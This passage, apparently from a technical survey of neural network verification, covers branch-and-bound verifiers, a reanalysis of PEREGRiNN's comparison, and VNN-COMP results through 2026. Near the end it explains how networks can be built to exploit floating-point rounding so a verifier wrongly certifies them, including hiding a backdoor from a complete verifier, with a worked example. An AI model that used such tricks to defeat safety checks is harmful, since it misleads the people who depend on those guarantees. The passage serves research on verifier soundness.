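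| The number of subproblems falls but the total time rises | Too much tightening per subproblem | Tighten only the most influential neurons |

Each split removes one subproblem from the list and creates two, so the list grows whenever more than half of the new subproblems remain unresolved. This is normal near the start, when few phases are fixed. If it continues at greater depth, a faster GPU only makes the list grow faster.

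Experiments with complete clipping show that tightening too many neurons can slow verification. On one CIFAR-10 network, the verifier proved 84 properties without clipping, in an average of 4.2 seconds. Tightening the 20 highest-scoring neurons in each layer raised the total to 86 in about the same average time. Tightening every unstable neuron cut the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 1,882, but the average time rose to 8.2 seconds and the verifier proved only 85 properties.

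On small networks, more work before the search begins can be worthwhile. For several fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues used 80% of the time budget to tighten some hidden neurons' bounds with mixed-integer programs, leaving the remaining 20% for branch and bound. If time runs out before the search finishes, the largest upper bound among the open and pruned subproblems is still a valid upper bound for the whole input region.

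## Comparing relaxation-based search with other complete methods

In 2021, Khedr and colleagues compared PEREGRiNN with four other complete verifiers. Neurify, like PEREGRiNN, relaxes the ReLUs and splits neurons. Marabou came from logic solvers, Venus from integer programming and nnenum from the study of reachable sets, but their methods have more in common than these origins suggest.

### Simplex with delayed case splits

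The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, keeps a value for every variable and adjusts the values until all the constraints hold. Reluplex extends it to ReLUs. At first it lets each neuron's input z and output h vary independently. Once the linear constraints hold, it finds a neuron where h differs from max(0, z), changes one of the two values to match the other, and repairs any linear constraint the change broke. It splits a neuron into its two phases only after repairing it repeatedly.

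In the running example, the search for a point with f ≥ 1.3 might start at x = (0, 0) with h1 = 1.3 and h2 = 0. This violates the first neuron's ReLU constraint, because z1 is 0 and h1 should be too. Moving to x = (0.3, 1) raises z1 to 1.3 but lowers f to 1.0, so simplex raises h1 to 1.6 to bring f back to 1.3. The next repair moves x1 to 0.6 and h1 to 1.9. After each repair, h1 still exceeds z1 by 0.3, because z1 is 1 + x1 along the edge x2 = 1, while the output constraint requires h1 to be at least 1.3 + x1.

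Reluplex therefore splits the first neuron. It uses only the cap h2 ≤ 2, without a sloping upper line. If the first neuron is active, f is x2 + 0.1 h2, and if it is inactive, f is 0.1 h2 − x1. Neither can exceed 1.2, so Reluplex proves the property after three nodes.

Marabou succeeded Reluplex in 2019 and originally used the same core method. By the 2024 competition, it had added a specialised convex optimisation procedure and bound propagation, and could divide a query among several processor cores, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

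### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake applied this to neural networks in 2017, in work that led to the tool MIPVerify. Each unstable neuron gets the phase variable s that cutting planes also use (1 for active, 0 for inactive). Khedr counts five constraints per neuron:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ us
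- h ≤ z − l(1 − s)
- s is 0 or 1

The encoding is exact because it forces h = max(z, 0) for either value of s. If s = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then makes z non-negative. If s = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and z cannot be positive.

To see why letting s take any value from 0 to 1 gives the triangle relaxation, multiply the third constraint by −l and the fourth by u, both of which are positive, and add them. The terms in s cancel, leaving

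(u − l)h ≤ u(z − l),

which is the triangle's upper line. The relaxation also contains every point of the triangle, because setting s = (z − l)/(u − l) makes the right-hand sides of both constraints equal to the height of that line.

In the running example, the relaxed solution at (−1, 1) has s1 = 0.5 and s2 = 0. Only s1 is fractional, so the solver branches on it, which is the same as conditioning the first neuron.

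The encoding is exact for any valid bounds l and u, but tighter bounds give a tighter relaxation. Tools of this type therefore use interval arithmetic or linear programming to compute bounds before they call the solver.

Venus adds constraints between neurons whose phases depend on each other. For example, a neuron with pre-activation −x1 − x2 − 1 is never active when the first neuron of the running example is, so Venus could add the constraint that their s variables sum to at most 1. The triangle relaxations alone would allow both variables to be 1/2 or more at the same input.

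### Exact reachable sets

A reachability method computes the set of values that each layer can produce. nnenum represents these sets as star sets, each consisting of a polytope and an affine map from the polytope to the current layer's values. Passing the set through a weighted sum changes only the map. If the input z to a ReLU takes both positive and negative values over the set, the method cuts the polytope along z = 0 and continues with both parts.

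In the running example, the cuts produce the same four pieces of the square as the hand calculation. Together, the pieces give the exact output range, −0.8 to 1.0, from which we can answer the verification question for any threshold.

Exact sets can also describe every violation. If outputs of 0.9 or more were unsafe, the piece where f = x2 would contain violations wherever x2 ≥ 0.9. The verifier NNV, which also uses star sets, can construct the complete set of unsafe inputs this way, whereas most verifiers stop at a single counterexample.

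The drawback is the number of pieces. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) describes nnenum's approach as enumerating paths, and there can be as many paths as combinations of phases. nnenum reduces the work by using several levels of approximation. If an over-approximation of the output set for part of the input is already safe, nnenum doesn't need to cut that part any further.

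### The same search in different forms

Bunel and colleagues showed in their 2017 and 2020 papers that methods based on logic solvers and on integer programming are both forms of branch and bound. nnenum follows the same pattern but stores sets instead of constraints.

| Verifier | How it rules out a subproblem | How it chooses the next split |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Linear constraints with h capped at u | The neuron it has repaired most often |
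| Planet | Triangle linear program | A logic solver decides |
| MIPVerify | Triangle linear program with the solver's cuts | The integer programming solver decides |
| nnenum | Over-approximated reachable set | Follows the order of the layers |
| PEREGRiNN | Linear program and symbolic intervals | Most slack in the earliest layer |

On this view, the methods differ in speed because of their bounds, the order in which they split, and the quality of their code. Which one is fastest can depend on the problem. In *Global optimization of objective functions represented by ReLU networks*, Strong, Wu and colleagues (2021) extended Marabou to optimise a function that a network computes, and found that the extended Marabou and MIPVerify had complementary strengths.

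### PEREGRiNN against four verifiers

Khedr and colleagues ran the five verifiers on their 300 MNIST cases. In their April 2021 preprint, PEREGRiNN solved 206 cases, nnenum 172, Venus 159, Neurify 149 and Marabou 125. The later conference version lowers PEREGRiNN's total to 190, with no explanation, and leaves the other totals unchanged. This reduces PEREGRiNN's lead over nnenum from 34 cases to 18.

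The conference version gives the time limit as 600 seconds, while the preprint gives it as 300. The preprint's appendix lists every run, and the totals match only if the limit was 600 seconds. The table below comes from counting those runs.

| Verifier | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Total in 600 s | Total in 300 s | Total in 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEREGRiNN | 133 | 73 | 206 | 197 | 46 |
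| nnenum | 122 | 50 | 172 | 168 | 98 |
| Venus | 94 | 65 | 159 | 155 | 39 |
| Neurify | 101 | 48 | 149 | 148 | 138 |
| Marabou | 117 | 8 | 125 | 119 | 0 |

In the appendix, the verdict "sat" must mean that the property holds and "unsat" that it is violated, the reverse of the usual competition convention. Many images are "sat" at ε = 0.02 and "unsat" at ε = 0.05, which would be impossible if "sat" meant a violation, because any violation within 0.02 is also within 0.05. Khedr's thesis defines the labels the same way.

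Neurify was by far the fastest on easy cases. It solved 138 cases within a second but only 11 more in the remaining time. PEREGRiNN overtook the others only after about 150 solved cases. PEREGRiNN was particularly slow at easy proofs on FC3, the network with six hidden layers. At ε = 0.02, nnenum proved 28 images safe in at most 0.04 seconds each, while PEREGRiNN needed between 25 and 62 seconds for 27 of them.

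The preprint reports average speedups for PEREGRiNN of 1.25 times over nnenum, 1.35 over Venus, 1.4 over Neurify and 1.85 over Marabou. In the conference version, they range from 1.15 to 1.65. Dividing the average times in the appendix gives similar ratios if each unsolved case counts as 600 seconds. Unsolved cases then make up about 85% of PEREGRiNN's total time, so the speedups mostly reflect how many cases each tool solved and do not show that PEREGRiNN was faster on a typical case.

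### Contradictory verdicts

In nine of the 300 cases, one tool reports that the network is safe and another that it is unsafe. Most of these contradictions seem to come from a clerical error, because Venus's results from image 26 onwards match the other tools' results much better when shifted down by one row. On FC1 at ε = 0.02, for example, Venus reports image 38 as unsafe and image 39 as safe, while PEREGRiNN and nnenum report the reverse.

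Moving the rows removes five contradictions and creates no new ones. It also lines up Venus's timeouts on FC1 and FC2 with images that were hard for other tools. The misalignment hardly affects the totals, but it makes row-by-row comparison with Venus unreliable.

The other four contradictions are more serious because each involves a possible false claim of safety, which a sound verifier should never make. In three of them, Neurify reported "safe" where at least two other tools reported a violation. Neurify took 0.13 or 0.14 seconds on these cases, which is typical of cases where it found a violation, whereas most of its quick proofs took 0.01 seconds. The table may therefore mislabel these three results.

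In the fourth case, PEREGRiNN declared FC1 safe at ε = 0.05 after 391 seconds, while nnenum and Venus both reported a violation. Running their counterexamples through the network would show whether the violation is real, but the appendix lists only verdicts and times.

### How much the comparison supports

The most important limitation is that Khedr and colleagues switched off nnenum's adversarial search, which looks directly for violations, while PEREGRiNN kept its own initial sampling for counterexamples. Of the 34 cases that PEREGRiNN solved and nnenum did not, 24 were violations. If adversarial search had found all of them, nnenum would have solved 196 cases, close to PEREGRiNN's 206 in the preprint and above the 190 in the conference version.

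Marabou came last overall because it found only eight violations, but it proved more cases safe than Venus or Neurify did. PEREGRiNN found 45 violations on FC1 at ε = 0.05 alone, 44 of them in under 5 seconds, so running a simple attack before Marabou's search might have found many of them.

Running each verifier on a single processor core makes computation easier to compare, but it removes the benefit of parallel search, which Khedr lists only as future work for PEREGRiNN. The tools also used different linear programming solvers. PEREGRiNN used Gurobi, while nnenum used the free solver GLPK and added an option to use Gurobi only in 2024. The comparison is therefore between whole programs and cannot isolate the effect of the slack penalty.

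All three networks were small by later standards, but no tool could solve most of the hardest cases. On FC3 at ε = 0.05, PEREGRiNN solved 6 of the 50 cases, nnenum and Neurify 5 each, Venus 3 and Marabou 1. PEREGRiNN's clearest advantage was on FC2 at the same ε, where it solved 15 cases, 12 of them violations, and no other tool solved more than 6.

Khedr's thesis adds a test on a different problem, a neural network that steers a robot using distance measurements. The earlier method based on satisfiability modulo convex programming could handle at most 1,000 ReLUs. PEREGRiNN verified a network with 100,000 ReLUs in a single hidden layer in 69 seconds. (The thesis's text says "just a few seconds", but its table gives the longer time.)

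On this problem, deeper networks sometimes took much longer to verify, but the time did not rise steadily with depth. With 256 neurons per layer, PEREGRiNN took 0.9 seconds for two layers, 6,957 seconds for three and 4.4 seconds for five. Six layers of 512 neurons took almost ten hours. Each time is for one pair of regions in the robot's workspace, so differences between queries may affect the times as much as network size does.

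### Competitions up to 2024

The annual verification competition gives a broader comparison than one developer's tests, because the teams configure their own tools. *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) covers the 2020 to 2022 competitions, whose problems included image classification, control, reinforcement learning and autonomous systems.

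The 2020 event did not rank the tools. SAIL (2020), the Imperial College London group that developed Venus and VeriNet, reported that both were among the best on several benchmarks. The group also supplied three fully connected MNIST networks for the event, probably the ones Khedr and colleagues used.

*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes a competition among twelve teams that used standard file formats and hardware. VeriNet, which propagates symbolic intervals, won the award for the second-highest score and was the best tool on fully connected MNIST networks, according to SAIL's *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award* (2021). Khedr and colleagues did not compare PEREGRiNN with VeriNet, so PEREGRiNN's lead over the other four tools does not show that it was the best verifier for this type of network.

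PEREGRiNN and nnenum were both competitive on fully connected networks in 2022, but each solved many problems that the other could not. A user with both tools would therefore have had good reason to run both. In the earlier 300-case comparison, PEREGRiNN had solved every problem that nnenum solved.

By then, the fastest methods were replacing the linear program for each subproblem with the kind of GPU bound propagation that Xu and colleagues had tested in 2020. α,β-CROWN, which builds on that work, won the 2024 competition.

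However, a GPU did not guarantee a high place. Of the eight teams in 2024, the four that chose a machine with a GPU finished first, sixth, seventh and eighth. The teams that finished second to fifth, including Marabou in third and nnenum in fourth, used a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU.

These rankings partly reflect how many types of problem each tool could handle. Brix and colleagues explain that the best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received a proportion of that, so a tool scored nothing on a benchmark it did not enter. α,β-CROWN entered all 20 benchmarks, Marabou 11 and nnenum 10. A correct verdict earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost 150.

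The leading tools had also borrowed from one another by 2024. nnenum, for example, added bound propagation similar to CROWN's that year.

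## What verifiers can prove in 2026

The 2026 verification competition is the broadest recent test of these tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, or 94%. This rate can't be generalized to all neural networks, because the people who proposed the problems chose networks and input regions that a verifier had some chance of settling within minutes. Almost a third of the problems also come from one set of small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. It solved 91% of the rest.

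### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools. Whoever proposes a benchmark (a set of problems) also sets its time limits, which averaged about 2 minutes 20 seconds per problem. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half the teams vote for it. The scoring follows the 2024 rules and gives no bonus for speed. The maximum score is 2,400, from 24 benchmarks worth up to 100 points each.

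Each team chose one of three cloud machines of equal cost. Ten tools, including the top eight, used a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The other three used one with 64 cores and no GPU. In 2024, tools without a GPU took second to fifth place.

The table shows the top nine tools and their places in 2025, taken from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

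| Tool | Place in 2026 | Place in 2025 | Score | Proved safe | Found unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | – | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 6 | 4 | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | 7 | – | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
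| n2v | 8 | – | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | – | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

The competition grew from 16 regular benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026, so scores from the two years are not comparable. NeuralSAT would have finished just ahead of PyRAT in 2026 if it had not been penalised on one benchmark. Neither Marabou, which came third in 2024, nor PEREGRiNN appears in the 2025 or 2026 rankings, so the competition doesn't show how well a verifier that penalises slack currently performs.

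α,β-CROWN got the full 100 points on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Its team proposed seven of the 24, some with collaborators, which might have favoured the tool, but those seven include all three benchmarks on which another tool beat it.

### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck came second in its first competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who also entered nnenum, built it over two months. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, and call the result "vibe-coded", a term for software that a person directs and an AI writes.

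The tool combines most of the methods already described: bound propagation with tuned slopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on the GPU. It also uses zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that a verifier can pass through a network quickly. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers think the GPU search may be new, but the other methods came from published research.

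Vibecheck solved 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, which several research groups have developed for years. It matched or beat α,β-CROWN on 15 of the 24 benchmarks, and the competition recorded no wrong verdicts for it. It lost the most points on road-sign classifiers, where it found 22 violations and α,β-CROWN found 36. nnenum, the team's older tool, solved 1,378 problems, but it entered about half as many benchmarks and ran without a GPU.

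### What search adds to relaxation

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs a gradient attack and then bound propagation, first with fixed slopes and then with tuned ones. If neither settles the problem, it returns "unknown". It never splits a neuron or an input, so its results show what relaxation can prove without a search.

SuperSimple proved 544 properties safe and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982, but the competition's statistics count SuperSimple on only 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN on 24. On the 16 benchmarks where the result tables list both tools, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,607, so relaxation alone gave about a third as many proofs.

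Even this comparison puts SuperSimple at a disadvantage, because the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude the images that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple proved no properties on either, while α,β-CROWN proved 266 across the two. Leaving out both benchmarks raises the share to 41%. The table shows how much the share varies.

| Benchmark | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
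|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Digit classifiers under image distortions | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| Text classifiers | 161 | 418 |
| Power systems | 17 | 62 |
| Networks in computer systems (NN4Sys) | 26 | 194 |

Some of the difference comes from hardware, since SuperSimple ran on the machine without a GPU. This probably mattered little on ACAS Xu, where SuperSimple's proofs mostly took 6 to 10 seconds, far below the 116-second limit. It therefore failed on the other properties because its bounds were too loose. α,β-CROWN also has cuts and mixed-integer programming, so splitting accounts for only part of the remaining difference.

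Search matters much less for finding violations than for proving properties. On the shared benchmarks, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations and α,β-CROWN found 1,087. More than half of the difference of 80 comes from SoundnessBench, whose proposers hid violations from gradient attacks. A user who mainly wants to find violations can therefore get most of the benefit from an attack, but proofs usually require a search as well.

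### Results by kind of problem

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on ten benchmarks, from the largest network to the smallest. The third column is the number of input values that can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
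| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Power systems | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
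| Stability of a controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

Image robustness is still the main source of failures. Of the 209 regular-track problems that α,β-CROWN did not solve, 190 came from five image benchmarks. With 100 seconds per image, it solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 problems and 88.5% of the TinyImageNet problems. Both sets exclude problems that are easy to prove, so the success rate on randomly chosen images would be higher.

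ACAS Xu, by contrast, no longer distinguishes between the best tools, since α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems. One of the harder safe instances took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds.

The two control benchmarks require checking much larger regions than a small box around one image. A safety certificate is a function that marks out a set of states that are safe and that the system never leaves. Here a neural network represents that function, and the verifier must check both conditions over the entire bounded state space. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 problems.

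The stability benchmark concerns a controller for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from rest and must keep decreasing as the controller acts. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, and no other tool proved any of them safe. A small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion, so the proof applies to the real equations only as far as that network matches them.

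In the power-system benchmark, a network predicts how much each generator should produce to meet demand. The verifier checks that the predictions never break physical limits, such as the maximum power flow on a line, by more than a set amount. The equations for these limits contain sines, cosines and squares, so a relaxation designed only for ReLUs is not enough. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems, Vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40.

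The text classifiers are small networks that take as input 30 numbers, which a much larger language model computes from a sentence. One classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. The verifier checks a box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. It does not check the language model, so a new rewording could still fall outside the box. Even within the boxes, 61% of the properties were false.

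### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but it could not settle 77 of the 200 problems on vision transformers with at most 76,000. What matters more is how much of the network's behaviour changes over the input region. Some VGGNet16 properties change only one pixel, and a small change leaves most neurons in one phase. The large lattice networks have only two inputs and mostly zero weights.

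What a verifier can prove also depends on the kinds of function in the network. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to set how much each patch influences the others. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and a verifier has to relax these products as well as the ReLUs. The transformers in the benchmark were simplified for verification, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The benchmark allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255.

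The tool ACT reported all 200 transformer problems safe, 77 more than α,β-CROWN proved. The benchmark's proposers had removed images for which they could find a violation, so the competition was unlikely to catch a wrong "safe" verdict here.

A network can also become harder to verify without changing its function. The ReLUSplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable. The third neuron of the running example, which is active everywhere on the square, shows how this can happen. Its output is x1 + 1, which we can also write as

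ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) + 1.

This rewriting replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones without changing f. The number of possible phase combinations rises from 4 to 16, and the triangle bound on f rises from 2.0 to 2.05. The benchmark has 120 problems and includes some original networks as well as rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, Bright solved 82, and SuperSimple solved 52.

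### Networks trained to be easy to verify

Certified training includes relaxed bounds in the training objective to make later proofs more likely to succeed. Proofs for these networks can still take a long time. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent certified training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. Those alone would take about 35 days if run one after another.

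| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

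The timeouts make it impossible to tell which of the first two networks is more robust. If every timed-out image were robust, the share of robust images would be 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wide one. If none were, the standard network's share would be almost 6 percentage points higher.

Verification timed out far less often on the CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 8/255 than on those for ε = 2/255. Training for a larger ε probably makes the bounds tighter, but it also lowers accuracy by more than 25 points.

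Kaulen then made a competition benchmark from 60 of the queries, 18 of which had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 violations, as many as α,β-CROWN, but did not prove any queries safe.

### Properties that relate two inputs or two networks

Some properties compare two runs of a network whose inputs can both vary, whereas robustness at one image compares the network's output on each changed image with a fixed answer. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study one such property, global robustness. It requires that any two inputs in a region that differ by at most ε give outputs that differ by at most δ. A car's cruise controller should have this property, since similar traffic should not produce very different actions.

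Suppose two inputs to the running example differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. If we bound the two runs separately, each output lies between −0.8 and 1.0, so these bounds only show that the outputs differ by at most 1.8. The calculation ignores how close the inputs are.

A better method bounds the differences directly. Write Δ for the value in the first run minus the value in the second. The difference Δz1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and an upper line similar to the triangle's gives

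Δh1 ≤ 0.5 Δz1 + 0.1.

The second neuron has the same kind of bound, and together they give

Δf ≤ 0.11 − 0.45 Δx1 + 0.45 Δx2 ≤ 0.2.

The true maximum is 0.1. Splitting on whether Δz1 is positive or negative lowers the bound to 0.11 in both cases.

Fukuda and colleagues' tool SABRE splits differences in this way. On 817 problems, including ACAS Xu and several image classifiers, it solved more than methods that split the neurons of each run separately. However, SABRE is incomplete because the sign of Δz1 does not determine Δh1. For example, when Δz1 is 0.1, Δh1 is 0.1 if the neuron is active in both runs and 0 if it is inactive in both.

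The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's file format, could not describe several runs of a network or several networks, so proposers had to build such comparisons into the network itself. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, can express them directly and also supports nonlinear constraints. Four of the six benchmarks in the competition's extended track exist only in the new format.

Two of these use ACAS Xu networks. Judging by their names, "isomorphic" compares two networks of the same shape and "monotonic" checks whether an output moves in one direction as an input increases. On the isomorphic benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and found 4 violations, while PyRAT proved 40 and Vibecheck proved 34. All 50 monotonicity properties were false, so that benchmark tested only whether verifiers could find violations. α,β-CROWN also proved all 194 properties in NN4Sys, some of which require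 a network's output to rise when its input does.

### Controllers in a loop

A controller's output changes the state of the system, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. To verify 50 steps, a verifier has to analyze 50 copies of the network joined by the equations of motion. Any relaxation error at one step enlarges the set of states that the verifier has to cover at the next.

CLIPPER, a verifier that Akinwande and colleagues introduced in 2026, puts linear bounds on the equations of motion so bounds can propagate through the whole chain. On two test systems, splitting a state's range at intermediate steps made the final set of states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start, with the same number of subproblems.

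The test suite has 12 problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. Eight of the specifications appear to hold, and CLIPPER proved six of them. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds for 50 steps of a cruise-control system with six state variables, while the next fastest tool took 10 seconds. CORA proved five of the same six specifications and was faster than CLIPPER on three, including a navigation problem that took CLIPPER 865 seconds and CORA 265.

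No tool solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables, or the spacecraft docking problem, which has only four. The proofs treat time as a series of fixed steps, so they do not cover what a continuously moving system does between steps.

### Language models

Work on GPT-style models is at a much earlier stage. Ladner and colleagues list ZonoGPT, an attempt by NeuralSAT's developers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. It checks whether the model's most likely next token, out of 50,257, stays the same when the numbers that represent the input text change slightly. Changing a word usually changes those numbers much more.

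At a perturbation size of 0.002, the method verified 40% of 50 text samples, using a safety multiplier of 2.0 to allow for errors in its approximation. A multiplier of 1.5 raised the share to 54%, but some of the verdicts were wrong. With the 2.0 multiplier, random sampling and gradient attacks found no wrong verdicts in 150 tests on GPT-2. Such tests cannot rule out wrong verdicts, so the 40% result is weaker evidence than a proof from a sound verifier.

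## Checking that a verdict can be trusted

A "safe" verdict, unlike an "unsafe" one, usually comes with no evidence that users can check, so they have to trust the algorithm, the code, the solver and the computer's arithmetic. A soundness proof covers only the algorithm and assumes exact arithmetic.

### How a tolerance can hide a violation

Linear programming solvers use floating-point numbers, which carry a fixed number of digits, so they have to allow small errors. They typically treat a constraint as satisfied if a point violates it by no more than about a millionth. A solver can therefore report that a slightly infeasible program is feasible, which usually leads to an extra split rather than a wrong proof.

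Other tolerances are more dangerous. Suppose a solver treats every coefficient smaller than 10⁻⁹ as zero. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, a ReLU network still computes the same function. We can therefore rewrite the running example as

h1 = ReLU(10¹⁰ (x1 + x2)) and f = 10⁻¹⁰ h1 + 0.1 h2 − x1.

On the right half of the square, where x1 ≥ 0, f can reach 0.9. At (1, 1), for example, h1 = 2 × 10¹⁰ and h2 = 0, so f = 1.0. But the solver drops the first term and works with 0.1 h2 − x1, which never exceeds 0.2 because h2 is at most 2 and x1 is at least 0. The solver therefore reports a feasible program as infeasible, and the verifier discards a region that contains a violation.

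Small errors in a hidden neuron's bounds can have a similar effect. If the true lower bound on z is −10⁻⁷ and the solver returns 0, the verifier treats the neuron as active everywhere. When z is slightly negative, the verifier then passes on z instead of the neuron's true output of 0, and large weights in later layers can magnify the difference.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Most networks run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. In this format 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. The sum

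100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000

is therefore 0 if the computer adds from left to right, but 1 if it cancels the two large numbers first or works in double precision.

Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that an attacker can exploit a verifier's floating-point errors. They trained robust image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and constructed adversarial images that contradicted a verifier's guarantees. If they chose the network's architecture or weights, they could also make CROWN give wrong results. Soon afterwards, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors to hide a backdoor in a network from a complete verifier. Tiny random changes to the weights defeated that attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected others to be possible.

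One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact value. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) explain in *No Soundness in the Real World* why this is not enough. Rounding this way gives what they call theoretical soundness, which means the bounds hold for the network's output in exact arithmetic. A user needs practical soundness, where the bounds hold for the output the deployed network computes, with its own rounding and possibly an order of operations that changes from run to run.

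To demonstrate the difference, Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The sum above shows how such a network could work. Call its result s, and replace the output of the running example with

f + 0.5 (1 − s).

In exact arithmetic s is 1, so the maximum is still 1.0 and a verifier can correctly prove that the output stays below 1.3. But on a device that adds from left to right in single precision, s is 0 and the output reaches 1.5.

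Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a switch like this, so the attacks matter most when the network comes from someone the user does not trust. But even with a trusted network, a company may verify it in one program and then run it in another, on different hardware or with weights rounded to fewer digits, and the proof does not automatically apply to the version it runs.

Jia and Rinard recommended modelling the floating-point details of both the verifier and the deployed program, or using quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes much more computation than theoretical soundness. Research on it continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Among the tools in the 2026 competition, PyRAT's developers say that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic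 when it runs on a CPU. (It competed on a machine with a GPU.)

### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Programming errors are harder to reason about than rounding, so developers look for them by testing. But testing is difficult because nobody knows the right answer to most hard verification problems. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that every property in the vision transformer benchmark was safe. No tool had found a violation in that benchmark, so nothing contradicted Marabou's results. They later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

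In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) create problems whose answer is known to be "unsafe" but whose violations are hard to find. They generate random inputs, and for half of them they choose a nearby point to serve as the violation, moving every input value by at least 98% of ε. They then train the network to misclassify the chosen points by a small margin but correctly classify every point that a gradient attack finds. To stop the network from forgetting earlier attacks, they reuse the attack points from the last 300 rounds.

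Finally, they discarded any problem for which a much stronger attack found a violation. This left 206 hidden violations in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined, the violations were on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly classified point, measured by the largest change to any input value.

A verifier that reports one of these problems safe must have a bug. The table counts such verdicts for each verifier, using the neuron-splitting version if the verifier had more than one.

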